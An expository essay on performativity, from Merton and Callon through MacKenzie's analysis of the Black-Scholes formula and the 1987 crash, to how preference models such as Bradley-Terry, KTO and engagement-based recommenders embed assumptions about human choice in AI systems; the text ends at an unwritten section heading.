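# Performativity when AI agents embody formal models of human behavior

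## What it means for a model of behavior to make itself true

In the social sciences, performativity is the effect of a model, theory or prediction on the thing it describes. A forecast about people, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect what it predicts, because people may read it, or use tools that depend on it, and then act differently. Sociologists began using the word for economic theory and markets in the 1990s. The same effect may now arise with AI systems that contain a formal model of human choice and use it to recommend, advise, invest or buy.

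Hayes (2021), in *New Sociological Approaches to Economic Rationality and Financial Risk*, studied automated investment services by opening accounts with twenty of them. Hayes, a sociologist, writes that he would "surely fail" if he had to pick the investments and run the calculations alone. The software ran them for him, and he came to hold something close to the portfolio that finance theory assigns to a rational investor, which is the portfolio with the highest expected return for its level of risk. He adds that he did not become a rational investor, even though his account looks like it belongs to one.

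Hayes's holdings fit the theory, but he fits it no better than before, so whether the theory came true depends on whether we mean his holdings or him. When AI systems embody models of preference and rationality, do their users come to resemble the models? If so, is the change in what happens to the users, what they do, or what they want?

### Austin, Merton, Callon

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed to sentences that describe nothing. His examples in *John Austin on performative utterances* include saying "I do" in a marriage ceremony, naming a ship as the bottle breaks, leaving a bequest in a will and betting sixpence on rain. Saying the words in the right circumstances performs the act rather than reporting it. Austin soon blurred this distinction. Ortmann explains in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* that Austin went on to argue that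 plain statements do things too ("the door is open" can inform or remind), and that any utterance may have further effects on the people who hear it.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton was interested in those further effects. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that prompts new behavior, which makes the account true. An anxious student can fulfill such a prophecy alone, by expecting to fail and worrying instead of studying. In a footnote, Merton also mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that the prediction does not come true. Buchter (2020), in *Promoting Social Norms via Microeconomics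 Teaching*, retells an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel in which forecasters predicted an American recession in 1947, businesses responded by cutting some of their prices to raise demand, and the recession did not come.

Merton's prophecies are mostly rumors and prejudices. In 1998, the French sociologist Michel Callon made the more provocative claim that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy". Other sociologists often objected that *homo economicus*, the calculating agent of economic theory, is too cold and simple to be a real person. Callon replied, in a passage reprinted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Economic Sociology, Homo Economicus, and Performativity of Economics* (2018), that *homo economicus* does exist, but not in a state of nature. He is "formatted, framed and equipped with prostheses" that help him calculate, and economics supplies most of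 the prostheses. Hayes and his twenty accounts fit this description fairly well.

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, argues that the borrowing from Austin confuses constituting something with causing it. Saying "I apologize" constitutes an apology, but writing down a model of a market does not constitute a market. People have to learn the model, program it, trade on it and persuade others to do the same, and these are ordinary causes with ordinary effects. Ortmann answers that Austin's theory already had room for such effects. The dispute is mainly about a word and leaves the causal claim intact, but Mäki's point implies that wherever a model seems to have changed people, somebody used it, and there is a chain of actions to trace. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) raise a separate objection about evidence. They examined the strong form of Callon's thesis, that economic theory can become true by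 construction, and concluded that the research up to then did not support it.

### MacKenzie's four terms

"Economics shapes the economy" covers several claims of very different strength, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) separates in *An Engine, Not a Camera*. Performativity is *generic* when people outside the university use a theory or model in practice, whether or not the use changes anything. It is *effective* when the use makes a difference, in any direction. MacKenzie identifies two special cases of effective performativity. In *Barnesian* performativity, which he names after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a model makes the world more like the model's description of it, while in *counterperformativity* it makes the world less like that description.

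A website might predict, hour by hour, how crowded a swimming pool will be. If swimmers check it but go when they would have gone anyway, this is only generic performativity. If the manager sees the forecast and adds a second lifeguard on Saturday morning, its use has had an effect, but the forecast may be no more or less accurate. If people who dislike crowds then avoid the Saturday peak and the pool is half empty at eleven, the forecast has undermined itself. If the same software is used for a bar, where customers want company, they may converge on the hour it marks as busiest, which makes the forecast more accurate than it would have been. Whether people's responses make a forecast more or less accurate depends on what they want from the information.

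The line between generic and effective performativity is less clear than this suggests. Ortmann points out that the people who use a model are part of the process under study, so any change in what they do already changes the process a little. The solution is to name in advance what might change, such as attendance at the pool, and ask whether it did.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, thinks "Barnesian performativity" is just Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy under a new name, but he also defines such a prophecy more strictly than Merton did. On his definition, at least some of the people involved must think their belief merely reflects a reality that it in fact produced. British drivers keep left because they expect one another to, but they all know this, so Biggs would not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. MacKenzie wants the separate term partly because "prophecy" suggests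 beliefs in people's heads. A model can also be built into algorithms, procedures and devices, where it has effects even if the users distrust it or have never heard of it. This is true of most AI products; for example, a customer of an automated investment service need not believe in portfolio theory or know it exists.

He also denies that just any model can make itself true. If traders adopted a badly wrong formula for prices, some would lose money steadily and others would exploit them, and the formula would fall out of use. It's less clear that a bad model in consumer software would be dropped this way, because someone who receives slightly unsuitable recommendations for years may never notice a loss.

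The two special cases are not the only possibilities. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford discuss a family of financial models, championed by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, that people used as warnings, to make the world the models describe less likely.

### Models of choice

The models discussed here are formal accounts of how people choose. Each starts with a set of options and a person's ranking of them. Textbook economics, as Buchter summarizes it, requires the ranking to be complete (she can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). For any finite set of options, a ranking with both properties can be written as numbers, called *utility*, with a higher number for a better option. These numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else inside the person; at this stage only their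 order matters. She then maximizes utility, meaning that she takes the available option with the highest number. Where results are uncertain, *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Other models allow for mistakes, so that she is more likely, but not certain, to pick a better option.

In a model of a shopper choosing among three packets of pasta, her utility for each packet is its taste score minus *w* times its price, where *w* stands for how much money matters to her.

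| Pasta | Taste | Price | Utility if *w* = 1 | Utility if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Middling | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Dear | 7 | 5 | 2 | −8 |

With *w* at 1 she buys the middling pasta. With *w* at 3 she buys the cheap one.

Nobody can look up her *w*, so economists tend to work backwards from her purchases, an approach called *revealed preference* that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If she takes the middling packet while the cheap one is on the shelf, she has revealed that she prefers it. If she takes the cheap one another day from the same shelf at the same prices, no single ranking without ties explains both purchases. The method assumes that she noticed all the options, that she chose on purpose, and that her wants did not change between observations.

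These assumptions matter. Suppose the shop stops stocking the middling pasta. With *w* still at 1, the shopper now buys the cheap one, since 3 beats 2. An analyst who sees only her receipts may well decide that she has become thriftier, while one who also knows the middling pasta is gone will conclude that she hasn't changed.

The strength of a model's assumptions also matters. Utility can include concern for other people, and Buchter notes that some textbook models allow for this, although the textbooks present rationality as self-interest. If "rational" means only that someone's choices are consistent, both generous and selfish people can qualify, and there is little room for either to become more like the model. If it means that people care only about their own monetary gain, the model can be plainly wrong about someone at first and become less wrong as that person's behavior changes.

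### Outcome, behavior, preference

In *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, Caliskan reports on a review, conducted with MacKenzie and others, of 3,532 works with "performativity" in their titles. Caliskan complains that in parts of this literature everything had begun to look performative. The remedy is to ask exactly what changes, and the answers include devices and the people who use them. For models of choice, the category of people needs to be divided further.

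Suppose the shopper hands her grocery order to an app whose designers assumed that people want the lowest price. The app orders the cheapest pasta, so the contents of her cupboard now fit the designers' assumption. The outcome has changed, although she did nothing to bring this about except sign up.

She then goes to the shop herself and takes the cheap packet, either out of habit or because months of deliveries have made her forget that the middling one exists. Her behavior has changed, but her wants may not have. In that case, she would go back to the middling pasta if someone reminded her of it.

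In a preference shift, she takes the cheap packet even with all three in front of her, at the old prices and with time to think, because saving money matters more to her than it used to. In the notation above, *w* has gone up. This is hard to establish from the outside, because she would make the same purchase if she had only found out that cheap pasta tastes better than she had supposed, and most people would call that learning rather than a new desire.

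### Four tests

Four questions help sort real cases. Is the model in use? Does behavior differ from what it would have been without the model? If it differs, has it moved towards the model's description or away from it? Does the change last after the system is gone?

Whether a model is used is the easiest thing to check, though MacKenzie warns against relying on what people say and write, since a model may be built into a procedure that nobody discusses. People can also talk about a model that has little effect. He cites a suggestion by Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah that the American auctions of broadcasting spectrum, a celebrated use of game theory, would have ended much the same way without it.

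Testing whether use makes a difference requires a comparison, and Biggs describes one from pain research. Doctors give one group of patients a painkiller openly and give another group the same drug through a drip without telling them. Any extra relief in the open group comes from believing in the treatment. An experimenter can do something similar with an AI system by giving it to a random half of a group of volunteers. Beliefs are hard to manipulate, however. In one caffeine experiment, the experimenters gave some people a placebo and told them so, but a third of them still thought they had had caffeine. Biggs therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of belief.

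Without random assignment, the comparison is much weaker. Buchter discusses a 1981 experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, in which participants decided how much to invest in a common pool that benefits the whole group. Under strict game theory, everyone would invest nothing. Economists invested less than other participants. Studying economics might have caused this, but people who choose to study it may have been different to begin with.

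In the same experiment, the economists still invested something, so the strict prediction was false of them too. But they came closer to it than the others did, and Barnesian performativity requires only that behavior be closer to the model. Judging closeness depends on a measure of fit and a decision about what the model predicts in that case. MacKenzie concedes that both are open to argument even for market prices, which are unusually well recorded.

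MacKenzie's definitions leave out how long a change lasts. Merton's essay gives an example of a change that largely ended when its cause was removed. White unionists of his day excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many other jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to confirm the charge. Merton reports that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted them.

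If a user returns to her old choices as soon as an app is switched off, the app probably changed her outcomes, or behavior that depended on it, but not her preferences. If the new choices persist, her preferences may have changed, but habit or a social norm could also explain it. In Buchter's explanation of how economics teaching could make students more self-interested, for example, students learn that others expect self-interest in economic situations and go along with it. Lost skill can also look like a changed preference. A shopper who has let software compare prices for two years may be worse at it afterwards and pay more than she means to, even though she wants the same things as before.

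## How an option-pricing formula changed the market it described

Much of the interest in performativity goes back to the use of the Black-Scholes formula on the Chicago options exchange. This case is unusually easy to check because exchanges record their prices, which can be compared with the prices the formula gives. Over two decades, the two sets of prices converged and then diverged.

### The formula

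A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price (the *strike price*) up to a given date. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share costs 100 today, and a call lets its holder buy it for 100 in three months. If the share price is 112 by then, the call is worth 12. If the share price is 85, the call is worth nothing because nobody would use it. It isn't obvious what the call is worth today.

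The option-pricing formulas that economists derived in the 1950s and 1960s needed numbers nobody could measure, such as the return that investors expected from the share. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes got rid of these numbers. Someone who sells a call can protect himself by owning some of the shares, since a price rise that costs him money on the call earns him money on the shares. If he keeps adjusting the number of shares as the price moves, he can remove the risk. A riskless position should earn only the riskless rate of interest, because traders would rush to exploit anything better, and this condition fixes the price of the call. The economist Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, made the argument more rigorous.

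For a call that its holder can use only on the final date, and a share that pays no dividends, the formula is:

C = S · N(d₁) − K · e^(−rT) · N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) · T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the call, S the price of the share, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the riskless interest rate. The *volatility*, σ, measures how much the share price fluctuates over a year. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

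If the call above is priced with a volatility of 20% and, for simplicity, zero interest, then σ√T is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is −0.05. A table of the bell curve gives 0.5199 for N(d₁) and 0.4801 for N(d₂), so the call is worth about 3.99.

N(d₁) is also the number of shares that the seller should hold for each call, here about 0.52. If the share price rises to 101, the call rises to about 4.53. The seller loses 0.54 on the call and gains 0.52 on his shares. He should now hold 0.56 of a share, so he buys a little more. He falls slightly short like this whichever way the price moves, but the call also loses some value each day, which on average offsets the shortfall.

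Volatility is the only input that nobody can look up, so traders often take the option's market price and solve the formula for volatility. If our call trades at 5, the result, called the *implied volatility*, is about 25% rather than 20%. The procedure is a bit like revealed preference.

Volatility is a property of the share, not the option, so the formula predicts that every option on the same share with the same final date will have the same implied volatility. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

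Black and Scholes assumed that share prices follow a lognormal random walk, in which percentage changes are unpredictable and very large sudden ones almost never happen. They also assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow at the riskless rate to buy shares, and that short selling (selling borrowed shares) carries no penalties. MacKenzie calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Brokers charged high commissions, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T stopped investors from buying stock entirely on credit, and share lenders held the proceeds of short sales.

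### Chicago after 1973

The formula did not fit market prices well at first. Black and Scholes tested it on the small New York options market, using a broker's diaries, and found only an approximate match. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, and Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, found that its early prices matched the formula even less closely than New York's had.

Mathew Gladstein of the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette was one of the first people to trade with the model. MacKenzie and Bamford report that on the exchange's first day he found call prices 30 to 40 per cent above the model's prices, and telephoned Scholes in a panic to tell him his model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it. Gladstein then ran down the hall to ask his firm for more money, because if the model was right, other people were paying far too much for options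 and he could sell to them.

Gladstein's change of mind shows how the formula could influence prices. A trader who believes it sells options that look overpriced and buys those that look underpriced, and these trades push prices towards the theoretical values. Few traders could do the calculation in their heads on a crowded floor, so Black sold them printed sheets of theoretical prices. The sociologist Kieran Healy, in an online essay discussing MacKenzie's work, writes that other traders sometimes mocked those who carried the sheets for not being man enough to work without them.

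Subscribers to Black's service also received instructions for "spreading". Suppose that a call with a strike of 100 has an implied volatility of 25%, and another call on the same share, with a strike of 110, has one of 20%. A spreader sells the first and buys the second, without needing to know the share's true volatility. His trades bring the two implied volatilities together, which flattens the graph of implied volatility against strike price. Economists later tested the formula by checking whether this graph was flat, so they were looking for the same discrepancies that spreaders had been removing.

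The market's rules and costs changed as well. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argue that the theory succeeded partly because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. Before 1973 officials tended to regard options as a form of gambling, and one regulator compared them to marijuana and thalidomide. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes made the gambling issue "fall away", since a trader could now present his business as efficient pricing. The formula also assumed unrestricted borrowing, which regulators came to allow for traders who followed it. Under Regulation T, market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell options all day, became free to finance their protective share holdings entirely with borrowed money, provided that the holdings stayed close to the formula's ratio.

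By the second half of the 1970s, the gap between market prices and the formula's prices was small. The economist Mark Rubinstein studied options on thirty stocks from 1976 to 1978. His later paper, *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994), measures the gap by taking two options that differ only in strike price and finding the volatility that minimizes the larger of their two percentage errors. The remaining error, which no choice of volatility can reduce, was about 2% for 1976–78. Rubinstein considers this good enough for a working guide, though not for professional market makers.

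It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from people using the formula, because the exchange opened at almost the same time as the formula appeared. Before 1973, brokers sold options as one-off contracts that customers could not easily compare. The exchange standardized the contracts and let professionals compete to sell them, which would probably have lowered prices even without the formula. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that they can't separate the two effects. They put more weight on the flat line, because competition alone gives traders no obvious reason to make implied volatilities equal across strike prices, whereas traders could profit from doing so by following Black's instructions. This argument seems right only up to a point, because Rubinstein's figures begin in 1976 and there is no earlier figure on the same scale to show how far the line had moved.

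Healy worries instead that much of this history is ordinary institution-building. People lobbied regulators, computers got faster and the authorities abolished fixed brokers' commissions. These changes made the formula's assumptions more realistic, but sociologists already had adequate terms for them. He accepts only spreading as a clear case in which using the formula made it more accurate.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash

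In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, had an idea for protecting investors against falling share prices. Investors could buy put options, but these were expensive. The reasoning behind Black-Scholes implied that they could instead copy a put by trading shares according to the hedging rule. Leland helped found a firm that sold this service, called *portfolio insurance*, which became popular with large investors during the 1980s boom.

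Suppose a fund owns 100 shares at a price of 100 and wants to copy three-month puts on all of them, with a strike of 100. At 20% volatility and zero interest, the rule tells it to keep 52 shares and hold the rest in cash. If the price drops to 95 that day, the fund should keep only 32. At 90 it should keep 16. A fall of a tenth therefore requires it to sell 36 more shares, and to sell them while the price is going down. (In practice, the insurers mostly sold futures on a share index, which are contracts whose value follows the index.)

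The derivation of the formula assumes that the hedger's own trades don't affect the share price, which is nearly true for one small fund. If many large funds follow the rule together, their sales lower the price, and the lower price then requires them to sell more. Traders call this a "gamma trap", after the Greek letter for the rate at which the required hedge changes as the price moves.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, more than on any earlier day, and futures on the Standard & Poor's 500 index fell 29 per cent. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated that if prices followed a lognormal random walk, the probability of that fall in the futures would be 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Leland's futures trader warned that making all the sales the rule required would drive prices to zero. MacKenzie recounts that the losers on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's index futures that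 night owed the winners about twenty times the sum that changed hands on a normal day. The exchange opened the next morning only because a bank agreed, with three minutes to spare, to cover the last $400 million.

The exchange survived, but the flat line didn't. Rubinstein's measurements for options on the Standard & Poor's 500 compare calls with strikes roughly 9% below and 9% above the level of the index:

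| Year | Minimum error of the formula |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

The 2% figure for 1976–78 was for single stocks, so it doesn't belong in the same series. In 1986 implied volatility ran from about 18.5% at low strikes to 17% at high ones. By 1992 it ran from 19% to 12.5%. This slope, called the *volatility skew*, means that investors pay more than the formula's price for protection against a large fall. Rubinstein calls it "crash-o-phobia". Writing decades later, MacKenzie and Bamford note that the flat line has never returned.

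MacKenzie and Bamford treat the 1987 crash and the skew that followed as counterperformativity, since a practice based on the model helped to produce an event that the model all but ruled out. Their argument requires that portfolio insurance contributed to the crash and that the crash contributed to the skew. The evidence for the second link is stronger. The crash very probably caused much of the skew, because the model's errors jump between 1987 and 1988. MacKenzie also cites later work by Jackwerth that found the skew too large for the actual behavior of share prices to explain fully, which suggests that fear plays a part. It is much less certain that portfolio insurance caused the crash. Many people had expected prices to fall, and MacKenzie and Bamford say that even in retrospect it's hard to know how much the insurers added to the fall. If they added little, the crash still contradicted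 the model, but it could have happened even if nobody had ever used the model.

### Would any formula have done?

MacKenzie thinks prices would not have moved to fit a badly wrong formula, even if traders had adopted it with the same enthusiasm, because using it would have lost them money. As an example, he imagines Black and Scholes making an algebra mistake that halved or doubled the correct value.

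Traders choose the volatility themselves. With a halved formula they could enter 40% instead of 20%, and the call with a strike of 100 would again come out at about 3.99, so nobody would see the mistake in that price. But the same change would price the call with a strike of 110 at about 2.15, when the correct formula gives 0.95. A rival could sell that call at 2.15, hedge it at a cost of around 0.95 and keep the difference. So a wrong formula can go unnoticed in one part of the market for a while, but someone who trades across strike prices has a reason to find it.

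Healy builds on this by arguing that the formula caught on because it was a genuine discovery. He thinks sociologists who say only that traders "enacted" it leave out the fact that it worked. He compares it to a trick that lets one player win at an established game. Once everyone has seen the trick, nobody can go on playing in the old way, so a real discovery also changes the game.

Some evidence from before 1973 supports Healy's view. The mathematician Edward Thorp arrived by what he called guesswork at a formula almost identical to Black and Scholes's, and in 1967 he began using it to find overpriced options to sell. He and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf had been earning well above the riskless rate on hedged positions, which should be impossible according to Black and Scholes's argument. The formula was therefore false as a description of 1967 prices, but it was already a good guide to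 making money from them.

That distinction helps with a wider dispute among management scholars. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005), in *Economics Language and Assumptions*, argue that a theory can fulfil itself, whether or not it was accurate at first, by shaping how organizations design their rules, what people expect of one another, and the language they use to discuss their choices. If managers assume that employees will shirk, for example, they may introduce surveillance and bonuses that teach employees to do only what earns a reward. Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, reply that objective reality and human nature limit this effect, and that a false theory cannot become true merely because people believe it.

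The halved formula supports Felin and Foss, since belief would not have saved it. But the real formula was also false of the Chicago market in 1973, in their opponents' sense of "false", because prices were far from those it gave and its assumptions did not hold. Felin and Foss's best answer is that the formula was already correct about what a call was worth to someone who could hedge, and that prices only moved toward that value. This answer is reasonable for options but harder to extend to the managers, because an outsider who thinks they have misjudged their employees has no simple trade that would both profit from the mistake and correct it.

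MacKenzie rejects the same suggestion, that the formula was the right way to price options and traders gradually learned it, because the formula's fit to prices did not last after 1987, as it should have if traders had been learning a permanent truth. A defender could say that the formula is right only while share prices behave lognormally, and that traders learned from the crash that share prices don't. This keeps the mathematics intact but gives up the claim that the formula gave the correct price all along.

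Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that Black-Scholes never became a self-fulfilling model, and that the 1987 crash is empirical proof that the financial world never fitted its underlying theory. He is right about share prices. A decade of trading on the formula did not make large sudden falls impossible, and MacKenzie agrees that the lognormal assumption never became more true. But option prices in 1986 were within about 1% of the formula by Rubinstein's measure, and Barnesian performativity requires only a closer fit in some respect. Brisset's objection refutes the stronger claim that the whole theory came true, but MacKenzie had already rejected that claim, writing that the theory's performativity was incomplete and tied to a particular period.

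Prices changed, and so did what traders did on the floor, but neither change required traders to want anything new. Healy points out that they were after money both before and after the formula arrived, and the case contains no evidence that their preferences shifted. MacKenzie even finds some evidence against a shift. A perfectly self-interested person would leave unpaid work for the common good to others, but the Chicago exchange was created because its founders worked on it without pay.

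The case suggests when a model is likely to move a market closer to its predictions. Traders had money at stake and could easily count their gains and losses, so they would soon have abandoned a formula that misled them. With one of Black's sheets, a trader could also act on the formula without understanding the mathematics, or even liking it. Most importantly, traders could profit by pushing option prices back towards the formula whenever the prices diverged from it. But nobody could make money by forcing share prices to follow a lognormal random walk, and that assumption failed in October 1987.

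## How models of human choice get into AI systems

Traders who used Black's sheets knew that a formula had produced the prices, but people using a chatbot or a video app usually can't tell whether it contains a model of human choice, or which one. Designers may have written one into the system as an equation. They may have trained the system towards a target, such as clicks, that makes sense only if people choose in a certain way. Or a language model may have learned assumptions about how people behave from its training text, without anyone intending it to.

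### Equations for human judgment

Developers train chatbots partly on human comparisons. A person, called a rater, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers want a number for how good each answer is, but the raters only supply picks, so they need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

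Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, called *rewards*, and only the gap between them matters. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. She has a 73% chance of picking A if its reward is 1 higher than B's, and an 88% chance if it is 2 higher. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper in this line of work, compares the rule to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

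The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give scores that make the raters' picks as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Bradley-Terry the canonical basis for a reward model, and *PrefO2O* (2026), a recent paper on learning from comparisons of behavior, still uses it.

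The rule assumes that each answer has a single underlying score, and that a rater who picks the lower-scoring answer has made a random error. Suppose raters pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Under the rule, each preference implies a score gap of about 1, so A scores about 2 points higher than C, and raters should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they tend to pick C over A instead, no set of scores fits their choices.

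Developers also end up modelling disagreement as error when they pool everyone's ratings. If 73% of raters always want short answers and 27% always want long ones, the fitted reward gap between short and long answers is about 1. The gap would be the same if every rater wanted short answers but chose long ones by mistake 27% of the time. A chatbot trained on that reward would lean towards short answers for everybody.

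Textbook economics also assumes that a person can compare any two options. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behavior and could say they were unable to compare the two. The researchers left those pairs out of the data, so the assumption held for the comparisons that remained.

The same idea works for more than two options, and for what people do as well as how they rate things. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, give a standard version, based on work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

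P(option j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_n))

U is utility. A person who follows this rule is *noisily rational*: she usually takes the best option, and she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The pasta shopper with *w* = 1 had utilities of 3, 4 and 2 for the cheap, mid-priced and expensive packets, so under this rule she buys them 24%, 67% and 9% of the time.

A program can use the rule in reverse to infer what she wants. Suppose it starts out treating *w* = 1 and *w* = 3 as equally likely, and then she buys the cheap packet. She would do that 24% of the time if *w* were 1, and 73% of the time if *w* were 3. Updating on this purchase with Bayes' rule raises the probability that *w* is 3 from 50% to 75%. If the program's data also show that the middling pasta was out of stock, the probability rises only to 58%, because she would probably have bought the cheap one either way.

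The inference also depends on her mistakes being random. If she takes the cheap packet because it is always at eye level, the program will wrongly attribute her choice to thrift. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from human comparisons, acknowledges that its method has no information about how or how much people are irrational, which can lead to poor inferences. Other products have different equations built in. For example, many automated investment services use an optimizer that assumes an investor weighs expected return against variance.

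Some designers have tried to build a more realistic psychology into their systems. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain why people often don't choose the gamble with the highest expected value. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. Each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. In the 1992 version, the median person values a gain of *x* dollars at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* dollars at −2.25 · *x*^0.88, so winning $100 is worth about 58 and losing $100 is worth about −129.

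KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and training maximizes a value that depends on the verdict:

value of a good answer = λ_D · s(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U · s(β(z₀ − r))

Here r measures, on a log scale, how much more probable the answer has become during training, and the reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the chatbot now gives. The function s is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry rule, β sets how quickly the curve levels off, and the two λs are weights. The result counts as a gain when r is above z₀ for a good answer or below z₀ for a bad one.

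The curve keeps the reference point and the declining effect of further gains. But loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, is missing by default, because good and bad examples both have a weight of 1. In most cases, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, so if anything the imagined person cares more about gains. They also leave out prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, since a rater never sees how probable a chatbot's answers are.

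They chose these settings based on benchmark scores and did not measure how their raters felt about gains and losses. A model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of math problems, against 40% for the same model trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that applies the Bradley-Terry rule without a separate reward model. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, the score on another benchmark fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

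KTO may work for reasons that don't depend on people following prospect theory. The correct answer to a math problem is the same however people feel about losses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation. The curve is flat at both ends, so training mostly ignores examples that are already easy or so hard that they may be mislabeled. Later researchers seem to value the method for practical reasons like these. *SLIME* (2026) highlights that KTO copes with having far fewer good examples than bad ones, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make models more factually accurate.

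Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO and a common algorithm for training on rewards have the same general form as KTO. Both therefore model people as having some of the biases in prospect theory, such as loss aversion, although neither contains any explicit psychology. Designers can thus build assumptions about human psychology into a training objective without ever having considered them.

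### Clicks as revealed preference

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos someone sees next, can rely on a model of human choice even if it contains no equation about people. Its designers train it to show items that people will click on or watch for longer. If they do this to please users, they are relying on revealed preference, because they treat clicks as evidence of what people want. Training a chatbot on its users' approval relies on much the same assumption.

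*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the designers to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest ate.

They turn this into a model of a user with two selves. Her considered self has some interest in what the platform offers, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it wants more. While the interest lasts, each item is worth *v* to her on average and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once the interest is gone, she would like to leave. But with probability *p*, the item she has just seen appeals to her impulsive self, and she watches another one that gives her nothing and still costs her *W*.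 Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Her expected number of items per visit, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her considered self can foresee all this, so if S would be negative she doesn't visit. With *v* at 3, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
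|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that can see only the middle column will keep making its content more moreish. Visits are longest, at 15 items, when *p* is about 0.91, where the user's benefit is exactly zero. If *p* rises any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user no better off than if she had stayed away.

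Longer visits can also benefit her. If the platform finds content that keeps her considered self interested, with *q* at 8/9 and *p* at 0, she again watches 9 items, but her benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform can't distinguish this case from the 9-item row of the table from visit length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the harm in this model comes entirely from the platform's mistaken model of them. They add that a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the same content would make the same mistake if clicks and viewing time were the only data available.

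The mistake also grows as the platform acts on it. When *p* is 0, visit length is a good guide to what the user wants. Pursuing longer visits leads the platform to content for which visit length is a bad guide, so acting on revealed preference makes it less accurate. The user's preferences stay the same, but her behavior moves further from them. In MacKenzie's terms, this would be counterperformativity. The result is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues also describe content for which engagement and benefit rise together.

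Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective that the considered self's wishes are a person's real preferences, and do not try to prove it. One might also object to this view, since someone who spends an evening on silly videos, and regrets it only because she thinks she ought to have been reading, may have enjoyed the evening more than their formula implies.

### What language models learn about people from text

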